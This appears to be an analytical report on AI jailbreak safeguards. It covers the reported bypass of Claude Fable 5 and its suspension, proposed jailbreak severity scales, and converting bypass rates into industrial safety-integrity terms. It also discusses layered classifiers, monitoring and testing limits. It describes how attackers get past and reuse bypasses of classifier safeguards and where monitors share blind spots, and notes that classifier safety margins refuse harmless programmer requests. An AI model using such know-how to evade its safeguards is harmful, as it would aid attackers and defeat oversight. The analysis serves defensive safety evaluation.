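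The weakest-model argument is strongest when the weaker model can do the same damage. If the best-defended model is also the most capable, its safeguards still keep the extra capability from people who can't break them. AISI calls the resulting delay an "adaptation buffer", time for defenders to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available.

For cyberattacks, that period may be short. In July 2026, AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Users can easily remove refusal training from a downloaded model, and the developer can't patch the copy afterwards.

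Developers of open-weight models can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of them by filtering the training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering worked well for open-weight protein models and largely preserved their other abilities, but that further training by a user might undo its effect.

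## How serious is a single bypass?

In June 2026, one reported bypass took Claude Fable 5 off the market worldwide for 19 days. Fable 5 is one of the two models in which FAR.AI later found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic said the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models, while the US government treated it as a threat to national security. The two sides had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is, and the industry has since proposed two.

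### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Mythos 5, which runs on the same underlying model but has fewer safeguards. Only a few trusted organisations could use Mythos 5 for defensive cybersecurity, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards therefore had to keep the public from using abilities that the underlying model already had.

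Researchers at Amazon got past those safeguards, and Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the government applied export controls to both models on 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* notes that this included those working for Anthropic in the US. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

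On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned on 1 July with a new classifier. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the settlement as a fragile truce.

### Why the government might have been right to worry

The government doesn't appear to have published a technical case for the order. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak.

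There is still a reasonable argument for caution. Anyone who got completely past Fable 5's safeguards would have something close to Mythos 5. Three days after the launch, it was hard to know whether the Amazon technique could lead to something worse. A short suspension to find out could make sense even if the answer turned out to be reassuring.

Earlier safeguards also gave some grounds for worry. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, noted during the suspension that testers were still finding narrow jailbreaks of Anthropic's classifiers and that stronger attack methods were on the way. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* argues that limited jailbreaks are still dangerous in high-risk domains, and that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. It also cites the Fable 5 suspension, which shows that a narrow jailbreak can seriously harm a developer and its customers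 but doesn't show how much one can help an attacker.

### Could weaker models do the same work?

In its defence, Anthropic reports that many less capable models, such as GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, could also find the vulnerabilities. It says all eight models it names could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. If that's right, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have done this particular work with another model.

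The strength of this comparison depends on how much help the weaker models got, which Anthropic doesn't describe. Finding a vulnerability in a large program is much harder than recognising it once someone has pointed to the right few lines. The comparison is fair if Anthropic gave the weaker models the same material and instructions that the Amazon researchers gave Fable 5, but it understates Fable 5's contribution if Anthropic gave them more direction.

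The comparison also covers only what the Amazon researchers got the model to produce. Someone else might have used the same technique to find vulnerabilities that no other model could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos 5 and allowed only routine defensive work. This claim matters most for judging the suspension, but outsiders mostly have to trust Anthropic on it.

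The exploit code fits less comfortably into Anthropic's account than the vulnerabilities do. In July, Anthropic published a list of the cybersecurity requests that Fable 5's classifiers should and shouldn't block, in four categories:

- **Prohibited use** includes ransomware and the sabotage of power or water systems.
- **High-risk dual use** includes penetration testing and writing exploits, which security professionals do every day but which Fable 5 should block until Anthropic has better ways to identify them.
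- **Low-risk dual use** includes finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find.
- **Benign use** includes debugging, installing patches and analysing logs.

Most of what Fable 5 did for the Amazon researchers was low-risk by this list. But writing an exploit is high-risk, with no exception for exploits that other models can write. So the one demonstration seems to belong to a category the classifiers should have blocked, even if it gave an attacker nothing new.

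### What "over 99 percent" covers

Anthropic responded to the Amazon report by training a classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic also says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough to help an attacker.

A block rate of "over 99 percent" means that fewer than one attempt in 100 got through. The share that got through could be one in 110 or one in 10,000, and Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it measured or how much they differed. Suppose it tested 1,000 rewordings of the attack, and the classifier always blocked 995 and always missed the other five. The block rate would be 99.5 percent, but an attacker who found one of those five could reuse it and succeed every time.

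Anthropic trained the classifier to stop this attack, so the figure doesn't measure how well the classifier stops unreported techniques. AISI kept finding new universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 after OpenAI had worked on fixing the earlier ones.

Oddly, the patch sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic found could do the same work. Opus 4.8 may refuse them, since it has its own safeguards. But if Anthropic's comparison is right, the patch took little away from attackers, because they could already get the same help from other models.

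Anthropic also reports that researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Department of Commerce that tests AI models, tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's summary includes no numbers, and CAISI doesn't appear to have published its own assessment. The praise covers the old safeguards even though the Amazon researchers had already bypassed them. CAISI may have thought, as Anthropic did, that the bypass was minor.

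### The safety margin and who pays for it

Anthropic's view that the bypass was minor depends on the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block anyway. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 (clearly harmless) to 100 (clearly harmful), and a certain disguise lowers any request's score by 20 points. If the classifier blocks everything above 75, a disguised dangerous request whose score drops from 85 to 65 gets through. If Anthropic lowers the threshold to 50, the classifier blocks that request.

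The disguise would still work on a request that normally scores 60, but that request was probably harmless. Anthropic calls such a bypass a minor jailbreak, and at the end of June it classified every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 as minor. Its other categories are narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones. The margin helps only against attacks that lower the score a little. A disguise that lowered it by 40 points would get the dangerous request past either threshold.

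The margin blocks innocent requests that score between 50 and 75. Anthropic still blocks a large fraction of low-risk requests this way, and the June patch added more false alarms. Anthropic hasn't said how many, so outsiders can't judge whether the patch was worthwhile. By the company's own account, the patch causes extra refusals for programmers and closes a bypass that gave attackers nothing new.

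### Two scales for rating jailbreaks

Anthropic also responded by proposing a standard for judging severity in future disputes. It argued that without one, developers can't agree on which findings to fix first and governments can't agree on when to act. In July, Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 ("informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 ("critical"). According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, it is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws.

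In autumn 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, which also covers cybersecurity. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Tom's Hardware calls the two documents strikingly similar but couldn't confirm that Anthropic had helped write the Forum's. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

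Both scales ask four questions about a jailbreak. The Forum scores each from 0 to 3.

| Question | CJS draft | Jailbreak Rating Framework, as Tom's Hardware describes it |
|---|---|---|
| How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | 0 for no gain; 4 for expert-level output, or a big speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused | 0 for no gain; 3 for roughly what the model could do without safeguards |
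| How many kinds of attack does it work for? | 0 if it works on only one vulnerability | 0 for one action or target; 3 for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| How easy is it to use? | Higher when the model does more of the work and the user needs less skill with AI | 0 if an expert has to steer; 3 if a novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| How easy is it to obtain? | 0 if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret; full marks if it's public | 0 if it takes heavy spending, special access or special infrastructure; 3 if anyone can look it up |

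The first question matters most because, under the CJS draft, a jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0 and the scoring stops there. Otherwise, the scorer adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Reviewers can raise that level if it seems too low for the real risk, for instance because no fix will be available soon, but they can't lower it.

Adding the scores is reasonable if each point stands for a fixed multiple of risk, because adding points is then the same as multiplying risks. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below, although it doesn't specify the multiple. But a jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on everything else gets the same total as one that scores 1 on all four questions, even though a developer would probably want to handle the two very differently. Being able to raise a level partly makes up for this.

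By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass that took Fable 5 offline had zero capability gain, which would make it CJS-0, the same level as a jailbreak that achieves nothing. An official who thought the technique could reach even slightly beyond existing tools would have to score the other three questions too, and might end up with a much higher level. A shared scale would have narrowed the June dispute to whether the technique went beyond existing tools, which both sides could test, though it wouldn't have settled the dispute.

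### Log4Shell, then and now

Anthropic illustrates its scale with three hypothetical cases in which someone jailbreaks a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in a very widely used logging tool that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Two cases are set in December 2021, when the flaw became public, and assume that no other tool could have found it, so the jailbreak is severe. The third is set today, when every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

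The Forum would also give today's case a zero for capability gain. Tom's Hardware explains that this score is both a floor and a ceiling for the others, so the jailbreak couldn't rate highly however easy it was to use. The Forum would leave it to a platform's ordinary policies and security ratings.

Some of the Forum's scores for the 2021 case depend on details we have to invent. Suppose the jailbreak gives the attacker the model's full abilities (3) but only for finding this one flaw (0), a novice can use it (3), and discovering the jailbreak took special access (0). The total is 6 out of 12. If someone posts the technique online, the last score rises to 3 and the total to 9. Under the CJS draft, a jailbreak this narrow would also score 0 for breadth, but reviewers could raise its level because the attacker had used it to find a new critical flaw in widely used software.

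Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools makes sense for deciding what to fix first. It is a weaker measure of overall danger, because the result changes as other models improve. If one company released a very capable model with no safeguards, the severity of many jailbreaks of other companies' models would immediately fall to zero on this measure, even though attackers as a group had become more dangerous. In aviation, by contrast, losing an aircraft is catastrophic whether or not a rival manufacturer's aircraft also crash.

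### Severity without a tolerable frequency

Aviation regulators set a maximum probability for each severity class that they want manufacturers to control, and the limit gets about 100 times stricter with each step up in severity. The CJS draft doesn't give a tolerable frequency for any of its levels. Tom's Hardware and Kumari, in *Explained*, don't mention any either when they describe the Forum's framework. Kumari presents the framework as a way to rank jailbreaks so that developers can fix the worst ones first.

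The Forum groups its last two questions under "likelihood", but they measure how easy a jailbreak is to find and use rather than how often people use it. A technique that anyone can look up might attract three users or 30,000. In ordinary software security, a separate tool, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw within 30 days. That estimate is still a forecast, and it doesn't set a limit on how much exploitation a company should accept.

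Anthropic bases the speed of its response on a jailbreak's severity. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, it promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. Quick fixes reduce the harm from each jailbreak, but they don't limit how many there are. A developer could have ten critical jailbreaks in a year and still keep this promise by responding to each at once, whereas an aircraft type with ten catastrophic failures in a year would be grounded.

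Before setting a limit, someone would have to define severity by the harm done. Aviation's classes do this by describing what happens to the people on board, but both jailbreak scales describe what an attacker gains. Kumari reports Microsoft's view that an incident's severity should depend on consequences such as unauthorised access, and not on the technique alone, which is closer to aviation's approach. The same jailbreak might then be trivial in a chatbot and serious in an agent that can open customer records.

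Someone would also have to decide how often each level of harm is acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes "risk thresholds", which specify an unacceptable level of risk in numbers, alongside thresholds based on what a model can do. But the Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) lists acceptable trade-offs between risk and benefit among the questions its members are still working on, and says answering them requires public debate and input from many groups. So the companies writing the severity scales don't think they should set the acceptable rates by themselves. That seems right, since the people a cyberattack would harm are mostly not the developer's customers.

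## How many orders of magnitude separate the two sets of numbers?

One of the best published results for an AI safeguard either beats the strictest industrial target or misses it by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on the unit. The conversions are simple, but deciding what counts as one test of the safeguard is hard, because a chatbot has no obvious equivalent of a flight hour or a pressure spike in a tank. A failure rate within an IEC 61508 range also doesn't by itself earn a safeguard a safety integrity level (SIL), which requires evidence about how its makers designed it.

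### Placing attack success rates on the SIL scale

The simplest conversion counts each attack prompt as a demand on the safeguards and each harmful answer as a failure, so the attack success rate becomes the probability of failure on demand. The loosest band, SIL 1, allows at most one failure in ten demands, so the 86 percent that Sharma and colleagues measured against refusal training alone is outside every band. The 4.4 percent they measured with classifiers falls in SIL 1. Anthropic claims to block over 99 percent of attempts using the technique that Amazon reported, so up to 1 percent could succeed, which is the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2.

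The strict end of the SIL 4 range is one failure in 100,000 demands. The three rates exceed that by about 4.9, 3.6 and 3 orders of magnitude.

These positions depend heavily on which prompts the testers chose. Red-teamers pick prompts they think will get through, whereas a relief valve faces whatever pressures the plant produces. Suppose nine out of ten harmful requests to a real product are plain requests that the safeguards always refuse, and the tenth is an attack that succeeds 4.4 percent of the time. The failure rate per harmful request is then 0.44 percent, which moves the same safeguards up to SIL 2.

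### One result in three units

The production-grade classifier system that Cunningham and colleagues tested allows a better comparison, because they reported both queries and hours. Bounty participants found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 queries and 1,736 hours of work. Dividing one by each total gives

$$\frac{1}{198{,}000}\approx 5\times10^{-6}\ \text{per query}\qquad\qquad \frac{1}{1{,}736}\approx 5.8\times10^{-4}\ \text{per hour of attack}$$

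The per-query figure is better than SIL 4 requires. The hourly figure is 58 times higher than the loosest limit for SIL 1.

If discoveries come at a constant rate, an attacker's chance of finding at least one such vulnerability in $t$ hours is $1-e^{-t/1736}$, which is 5.6 percent for 100 hours and about 44 percent for 1,000 hours.

| Unit | Value | Position on the scale | Distance from the strict end of SIL 4 |
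|---|---|---|---|
| Per query | $5\times10^{-6}$ | Better than SIL 4 | 0.3 orders of magnitude better |
| Per 100-hour attack | 5.6% | SIL 1 | 3.7 worse |
| Per 1,000-hour attack | 44% | Outside every band | 4.6 worse |
| Per hour of attack | $5.8\times10^{-4}$ | Outside every band | 5.8 worse |

The per-query and hourly readings differ so much because attackers send queries so often. The standard's two scales agree only at about one demand a year, and bounty participants sent about 114 queries an hour, roughly a million times as often. A failure rate that would be excellent for a valve with one demand a year is therefore poor for a safeguard that someone can try twice a minute.

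The constant rate is a convenient assumption but probably wrong, because attackers differ in skill. Suppose only one attacker in ten can find any vulnerabilities, and does so at ten times the average rate. The overall discovery rate is the same at first, but a randomly chosen attacker now has a 4.4 percent chance of success in 100 hours and only a 10 percent chance in 1,000, because the other nine in ten never succeed. Assuming a constant rate therefore barely affects the 100-hour figure but could easily make the 1,000-hour figure wrong by a factor of four.

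An hour of attack is also different from an hour of operation, the unit used in the hourly targets for aircraft and industrial equipment. Converting between them requires knowing how much time attackers spend on the system. One person attacking around the clock would produce about five serious bypasses a year. To meet a limit of $10^{-9}$ per calendar hour, all attackers combined could spend only one hour on the system every 66 years.

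### What should count as a demand?

Process engineers have a version of this problem. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, discuss IEC 61511, a related standard for the process industry. When a safety function has to act on demand more than once a year, the standard permits either a failure probability per demand or a failure rate per hour, and gives no guidance on choosing between them. When only one layer protects against the hazard, the link between the two is

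$$\text{hazard rate}=\text{demand rate}\times\text{probability of failure on demand}$$

In their example, a drum collects gas from a plant and must release it to a flare when the pressure gets too high. If the safety valve fails to open, a mechanical backup should open instead. They want failures to open when needed to happen less than once in 10,000 years. With two demands a year, the first safety function may fail on one demand in 200, which falls in SIL 2. With 20 demands a year, it may fail on only one in 2,000 to meet the same target, which falls in SIL 3.

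The same arithmetic gives a much stricter limit for a chatbot. Suppose a developer would tolerate one serious misuse every 100 years and, for simplicity, that every bypass leads to one. With one demand a year, the safeguards could fail 1 percent of the time. With 1,000 demands a year, they could fail once in 100,000 demands, which is the strict end of SIL 4. With a million, the limit would be $10^{-8}$, a thousand times stricter than the strictest SIL limit.

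A demand could be a query, a harmful request, or one attacker's whole campaign. The campaign seems the best choice, because what matters is whether the attacker eventually gets help, and a determined attacker won't stop after one refusal. But someone has to decide how long a campaign lasts, and the figures in the table are very different for 100 and 1,000 hours.

The per-query reading is the hardest to defend because attackers can reuse a jailbreak. Suppose an attacker needs 198,000 queries to find a jailbreak, then sends 10,000 harmful requests that all succeed before the developer notices. The failure rate over the whole period is 4.8 percent, about 10,000 times the rate before the discovery. If the attacker posts the technique and other people send a million successful requests, the rate rises to 83 percent.

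A valve can also stay broken after it fails, but its failure doesn't make the next pressure spike come sooner. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* reproduces the IEC's warning that the hazard-rate formula holds only if the protective system is adequately independent of whatever creates the demands. With a chatbot, the person creating the demands is also trying to make the safeguard fail, and will send more requests after learning that it has. Multiplying a measured bypass rate by a number of requests is therefore only a rough guide, even when both numbers are right.

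### From a bypass to actual harm

Aviation's catastrophic limit applies to a condition that kills people, while a bypass produces text or code. Several more things have to go wrong after a bypass before anyone gets hurt, and a fair comparison has to include their probabilities.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, build a model that does this. They consider novices with less than $30,000 who spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The expected damage per year is

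$$R=a\,D\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

Here $a$ is the number of attempts per year, and $D$ is the damage from a successful one. $f_T(t)$ describes how much time people are willing to spend, and $p(t)$ is the chance that someone who spends time $t$ succeeds. To find how much risk the AI adds, the developer calculates $R$ with the guarded model available and subtracts the value of $R$ without the model.

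In this model, safeguards delay an attacker rather than block them with some probability. If a novice needs 400 hours to complete a project with an unguarded AI model, and getting around the safeguards takes another 100 hours, the novice reaches the same chance of success after 500 hours. The safeguards reduce risk only if some people would give up before then. If 30 people a year would persist for 400 hours and 24 would persist for 500, the safeguards prevent six of the 30, or a fifth, from reaching that chance of success.

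Hours of red-teaming can go directly into this model, but an attack success rate must first be converted into a delay. At the bounty's pace of 114 queries an hour, an attacker who succeeded on 4.4 percent of them would get a harmful answer every 12 minutes. This figure is only an illustration, because it combines results from two different tests, but a success rate low enough to qualify for SIL 1 in a chemical plant may do little to deter an attacker prepared to work for weeks.

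Writing the chain as a product is a simpler way to see what we don't know. Every value in this example is invented except the 5.6 percent chance of a bypass for 100 hours.

| Link in the chain | Value | What jailbreak tests measure |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attackers per year, each spending 100 hours | 100 | Nothing |
| Chance that an attacker finds a bypass | 5.6% | Directly, though for bounty participants |
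| Chance that the answers are good enough to act on | 10% | Partly, through detail and accuracy |
| Chance that the attacker carries out the plan | 1% | Nothing |
| Chance that every other defence fails | 10% | Nothing |

Multiplying the values gives

$$100\times0.056\times0.1\times0.01\times0.1=5.6\times10^{-4}\ \text{per year}$$

or one successful attack in about 1,800 years. Per hour this is $6.4\times10^{-8}$, about 64 times the aviation limit for a single catastrophic failure condition. The gap has shrunk from nearly six orders of magnitude to less than two, entirely because of the invented values.

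If all four of those values were ten times too high, the true rate would be $6.4\times10^{-12}$ per hour, far below the aviation limit. If all four were ten times too low, it would be $6.4\times10^{-4}$ per hour, or more than five attacks a year. Some of the errors would probably cancel, but even an overall uncertainty of a factor of 100 in each direction gives a range from $6.4\times10^{-10}$ to $6.4\times10^{-6}$, which includes the limit. Better measurements of bypass rates can't narrow that range, because the uncertainty comes from the other links.

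The links also affect each other. If one of the 100 attackers posts a working technique, the others' chance of a bypass rises to nearly 100 percent, and the expected rate increases about eighteenfold, to one attack a century. If each attacker has a 5.6 percent chance, at least one will almost certainly find a bypass, so the expected rate depends heavily on whether that person keeps it private.

Usefulness and execution are also hard to separate. Anthropic's draft severity scale gives a jailbreak a lower score for capability gain if only some of its outputs work and only an expert can tell which. Such a jailbreak could be useless to a novice but save an expert weeks of work. But experts were already more likely to succeed without the model, so helping them may add less to the total risk. Clymer and colleagues deal with this by limiting their example to novices.

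They describe the result as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that it is generally more helpful than no model. That seems right, because a developer who writes down a number for each link at least shows others which number to dispute. But with so many unmeasured inputs, nobody should present the output as evidence that a system meets a target of $10^{-9}$.

### Can more layers close the gap?

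If two barriers each fail one time in 100 and their failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. Using both takes a system from the bottom of SIL 2 to the boundary of SIL 4 without improving either barrier. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) illustrates the appeal with ten independent techniques that each fail one time in ten, which would all fail together once in ten billion times.

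Shared causes of failure remove most of this benefit. Engineers often describe them with the beta-factor model, in which a share $\beta$ of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables the others too. For two barriers that each fail with probability $p$,

$$P(\text{both fail})\approx\beta p+\big[(1-\beta)p\big]^2$$

With $p=0.01$ and $\beta=0.1$, the result is about $1.1\times10^{-3}$, ten times worse than if the barriers were independent. Extra barriers can't bring the failure probability below $\beta p$, so with a 10 percent common-cause share they improve on a single barrier by at most a factor of ten. The ten techniques in the earlier example would all fail together about one time in 100.

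A common-cause share of 10 percent isn't pessimistic. exida's *The Importance of Considering Common Cause with Redundant Systems* gives the IEC 61508 ranges as 0.5 to 5 percent for programmable electronics and 1 to 10 percent for field equipment. For *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and found higher values. They suggested shares of 11 to 20 percent for equipment such as valves and gas detectors, where an industry handbook had assumed 5 to 7 percent. The results varied a lot between installations, and some had no common-cause failures for certain types of equipment. They concluded that earlier calculations for redundant systems may have been too optimistic.

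Those shares apply to groups of similar components, and AI safeguards can be more or less alike than those components. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured shared failures in systems that check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before it carries them out. Two AI judges each missed 10.5 percent of the 560 actions they should have blocked. Both missed the same 5.2 percent, compared with the 1.1 percent expected if their errors were independent. Adding the second judge therefore only halved the miss rate, which corresponds to a common-cause share of nearly half in the beta-factor model.

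A judge paired with a set of fixed text-matching rules did much better. The rules alone missed 13.4 percent, and the pair missed 1.3 percent, compared with 1.4 percent predicted for independent layers. Yang also expresses each result as the number of independent layers that would do equally well. Pairs of AI judges were equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.6 layers, and pairs that combined rules with a judge were equivalent to between 1.8 and 2.1.

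Evaluating each layer separately can be misleading too. When Yang added a set of rules for cloud services, the rule layer's own miss rate fell by a fifth, but combinations of the rules with three judges caught nothing new because the judges were already catching those cases.

Yang's test didn't include anyone trying to defeat the layers. An attacker who knows the rules can phrase an action so that none of them matches. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 53 percent of one set of unfamiliar actions. A high correlation doesn't prove that two judges share a flaw, because some cases may be hard for any judge. In Yang's data, difficulty explained 32 to 62 percent of the correlation, depending on how he measured it.

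Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from a probe and an external classifier were less correlated than scores from two external classifiers. This fits the pattern, because the probe works from different information. But they didn't publish the share of attacks that both detectors miss, so we can't calculate a common-cause share. The probe also shared training data with the classifiers and learned from labels that another constitutional classifier produced. Both could give the detectors the same blind spots.

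A more basic reason not to multiply these two detectors' miss rates is that, in the production system, the classifier receives only what the probe passes on, so an attack that the probe misses gets past both. If the probe missed 1 percent of attacks and the classifier missed 1 percent of the rest, the system would miss about 2 percent, not the one in 10,000 that multiplying would give. Similarly, a shutdown function needs both its sensor and its valve to work. Anthropic reduces the problem by setting the probe to flag traffic very readily, so that it passes on about 110 times as much traffic as the system finally refuses.

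Refusal training and the classifier system count as separate barriers because a harmful answer has to get past both. Sharma and colleagues measured the 4.4 percent rate with both in place, so it already includes the benefit of combining them. Reaching the strict end of SIL 4 would require a third barrier that stops all but one in 4,400 of the attacks that get past the first two. The best candidates are probably barriers that the prompt never reaches, such as screening of DNA orders.

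### What account bans, monitoring and patching add

Bug bounties mostly leave out the developer's response to an attack. Clymer and colleagues propose measuring account bans separately, so that they don't constantly interrupt the search for jailbreaks. Testers keep their accounts but are told when they would have been banned, and each simulated ban adds hours to their recorded time. A second team determines how many hours to add by trying to get past the identity checks on new accounts.

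The bounty data allow a rough estimate of how much account bans would slow an attacker. Cunningham and colleagues counted only participants whom the classifiers refused more than 5 percent of the time. At 114 queries an hour, that is at least 170 refusals over the 30 hours it took to find the one high-risk vulnerability. If the developer closed an account after every ten refusals and each replacement took two hours, bans would add 34 hours and roughly double the length of the search. Strict identity checks could add far more time. But if bans rely on classifier flags, an attacker who has found a prompt that never triggers the classifiers is unlikely to be banned.

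Monitoring after the fact is useful because it can take longer than real-time checks. Anthropic has described running more powerful classifiers offline to look for jailbreaks that the real-time ones missed. Reuse is what makes a jailbreak so dangerous, but it also gives offline review more chances to detect the attacker. If offline review spots one harmful session in five, an attacker who uses a jailbreak once has an 80 percent chance of going unnoticed, but one who uses it in ten sessions has only an 11 percent chance.

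Faster patching reduces the share of time during which at least one known bypass works, which is approximately the discovery rate multiplied by the time to a fix. Suppose attackers together spend 40 hours a week on the production-grade system and tell the developer what they find. At the bounty's rate, they find a high-risk vulnerability every 43 weeks on average. If each fix takes four weeks, at least one known bypass works about 9 percent of the time. If each fix takes a day, as with the hypothetical developer in the Clymer paper, the figure falls to about 0.3 percent, which moves the system from SIL 1 to SIL 2.

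The calculation resembles the one for a valve that seizes up unnoticed, with red-teamers as the inspectors. In the flare example, Lundteigen and colleagues found that a tenfold stricter target would require about 90 inspections a year at five demands a year. They considered this unrealistic, partly because so much testing would probably damage the equipment. Testing doesn't wear out software, so a developer can test its classifiers every day.

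But a developer can only fix a jailbreak it knows about. An attacker who keeps a jailbreak private and uses it sparingly could have it for months, and patching it within a day of discovery would then make almost no difference. The hypothetical developer in the Clymer paper tries to learn about such jailbreaks by paying bounties and buying them on black markets.

Response time also matters less for harms that take a long time to prepare. In one simulation, Clymer and colleagues let a universal jailbreak appear suddenly and defeat all safeguards. The estimated risk took three months to rise above the acceptable level because novices needed time to complete their projects. A developer that responded within a month would therefore have kept the risk below that level. The three-month figure depends on example parameters, and they leave faster threats as an open problem. A one-month response would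 be too late for a harm that someone could cause within a few days.

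## Could testing ever show that a safeguard meets such a target?

Testing can show that a safeguard meets a modest target, but not one of $10^{-9}$ failures per hour. Testing for that rate would take about 340,000 years of attacks without a success, and the testers would have to attack the way real criminals would. Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago, and AI developers are now trying several ways around it.

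### The rule of three

Suppose testers make $n$ independent attempts to get past a safeguard and all of them fail. If each attempt has a chance $p$ of succeeding, the probability of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that to 5 percent gives

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\text{so}\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a safeguard blocks all $n$ attacks in a test, the 95 percent upper bound on the attack success rate $p$ is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. If $p$ were any higher, a test with no successful attacks would happen less than one time in twenty. After 300 failed attacks, for example, the success rate could still plausibly be 1 percent. For failures that occur at a constant rate over time, the bound after $T$ hours without a failure is about $3/T$ per hour.

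Bounty participants spent about 1,736 hours attacking the production-grade classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues built, and found no universal jailbreak. The rule of three puts the discovery rate below

$$\frac{3}{1{,}736}\approx1.7\times10^{-3}\ \text{per hour}$$

This is a weak guarantee, because at that rate an attacker would have a 16 percent chance of finding a universal jailbreak in 100 hours and an even chance in 400. The count of zero also depends on requiring a universal jailbreak to answer all eight questions. Elsewhere in their paper, Cunningham and colleagues describe a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of target questions, and the one serious vulnerability in this system yielded answers to more than five of the eight. Counting it raises the bound to about $2.7\times10^{-3}$ per hour.

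The table shows how many clean hours each target would require and how many people, working 2,000 hours each, could supply them in a year.

| Target | Clean hours needed | Full-time testers for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of a bypass in 100 hours | 2,800 | 1 or 2 |
| 1% chance in 100 hours | 30,000 | 15 |
| 0.1% chance in 100 hours | 300,000 | 150 |
| 0.001% chance in 100 hours | 30 million | 15,000 |
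| $10^{-9}$ per hour | 3 billion | 1.5 million |

A large AI company could do enough testing to support the claim that a safeguard meets the 1 percent target, provided the testers found no bypasses. If they found one, they would need about 47,000 hours of testing in total to support the same claim.

### Why clean hours may prove less than this

The rule assumes independent trials, but an attacker's hours build on each other. Suppose anyone can find a certain jailbreak after 50 hours of continuous work, but no sooner. If 170 people each tried for ten hours, they would all fail, and the rule would give a reassuring bound. If 17 people each tried for 100 hours, they would all succeed. Both cases total 1,700 hours, so a developer that reports only the total leaves out how long each person worked, which determined the result.

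The rule also assumes that the system stays the same. Strictly speaking, every update to a classifier restarts the count. A developer with 1,000 full-time red-teamers and a weekly update would get 40,000 hours of testing on each version, which can't bring the bound below $7.5\times10^{-5}$ per hour. Earlier hours are still partly relevant if the update only made the classifier stricter, but the developer then has to show that it didn't introduce a new weakness. Even if the system doesn't change, earlier results may not stay valid, because attackers keep inventing techniques that earlier testers never tried.

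The assumption that test attackers resemble real ones may be the least realistic. For Anthropic's two-stage cascade, treating the bounty's 569,000 queries as independent gives an upper bound of about five universal jailbreaks per million queries. Yet experts outside the bounty broke the system. The bound might have been correct for the bounty participants, but it didn't apply to the experts, and more testing by the same participants wouldn't have changed that.

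### What software engineers proved in 1993

In the early 1990s, computers were taking over critical functions in aircraft and nuclear plants. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether anyone could establish beforehand that such software met targets like $10^{-9}$ per hour. They took a Bayesian approach, which starts from an observer's existing beliefs and updates them with the test results. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the observer's probability that the software will survive another $t$ hours is

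$$P=\left(\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}\right)^a$$

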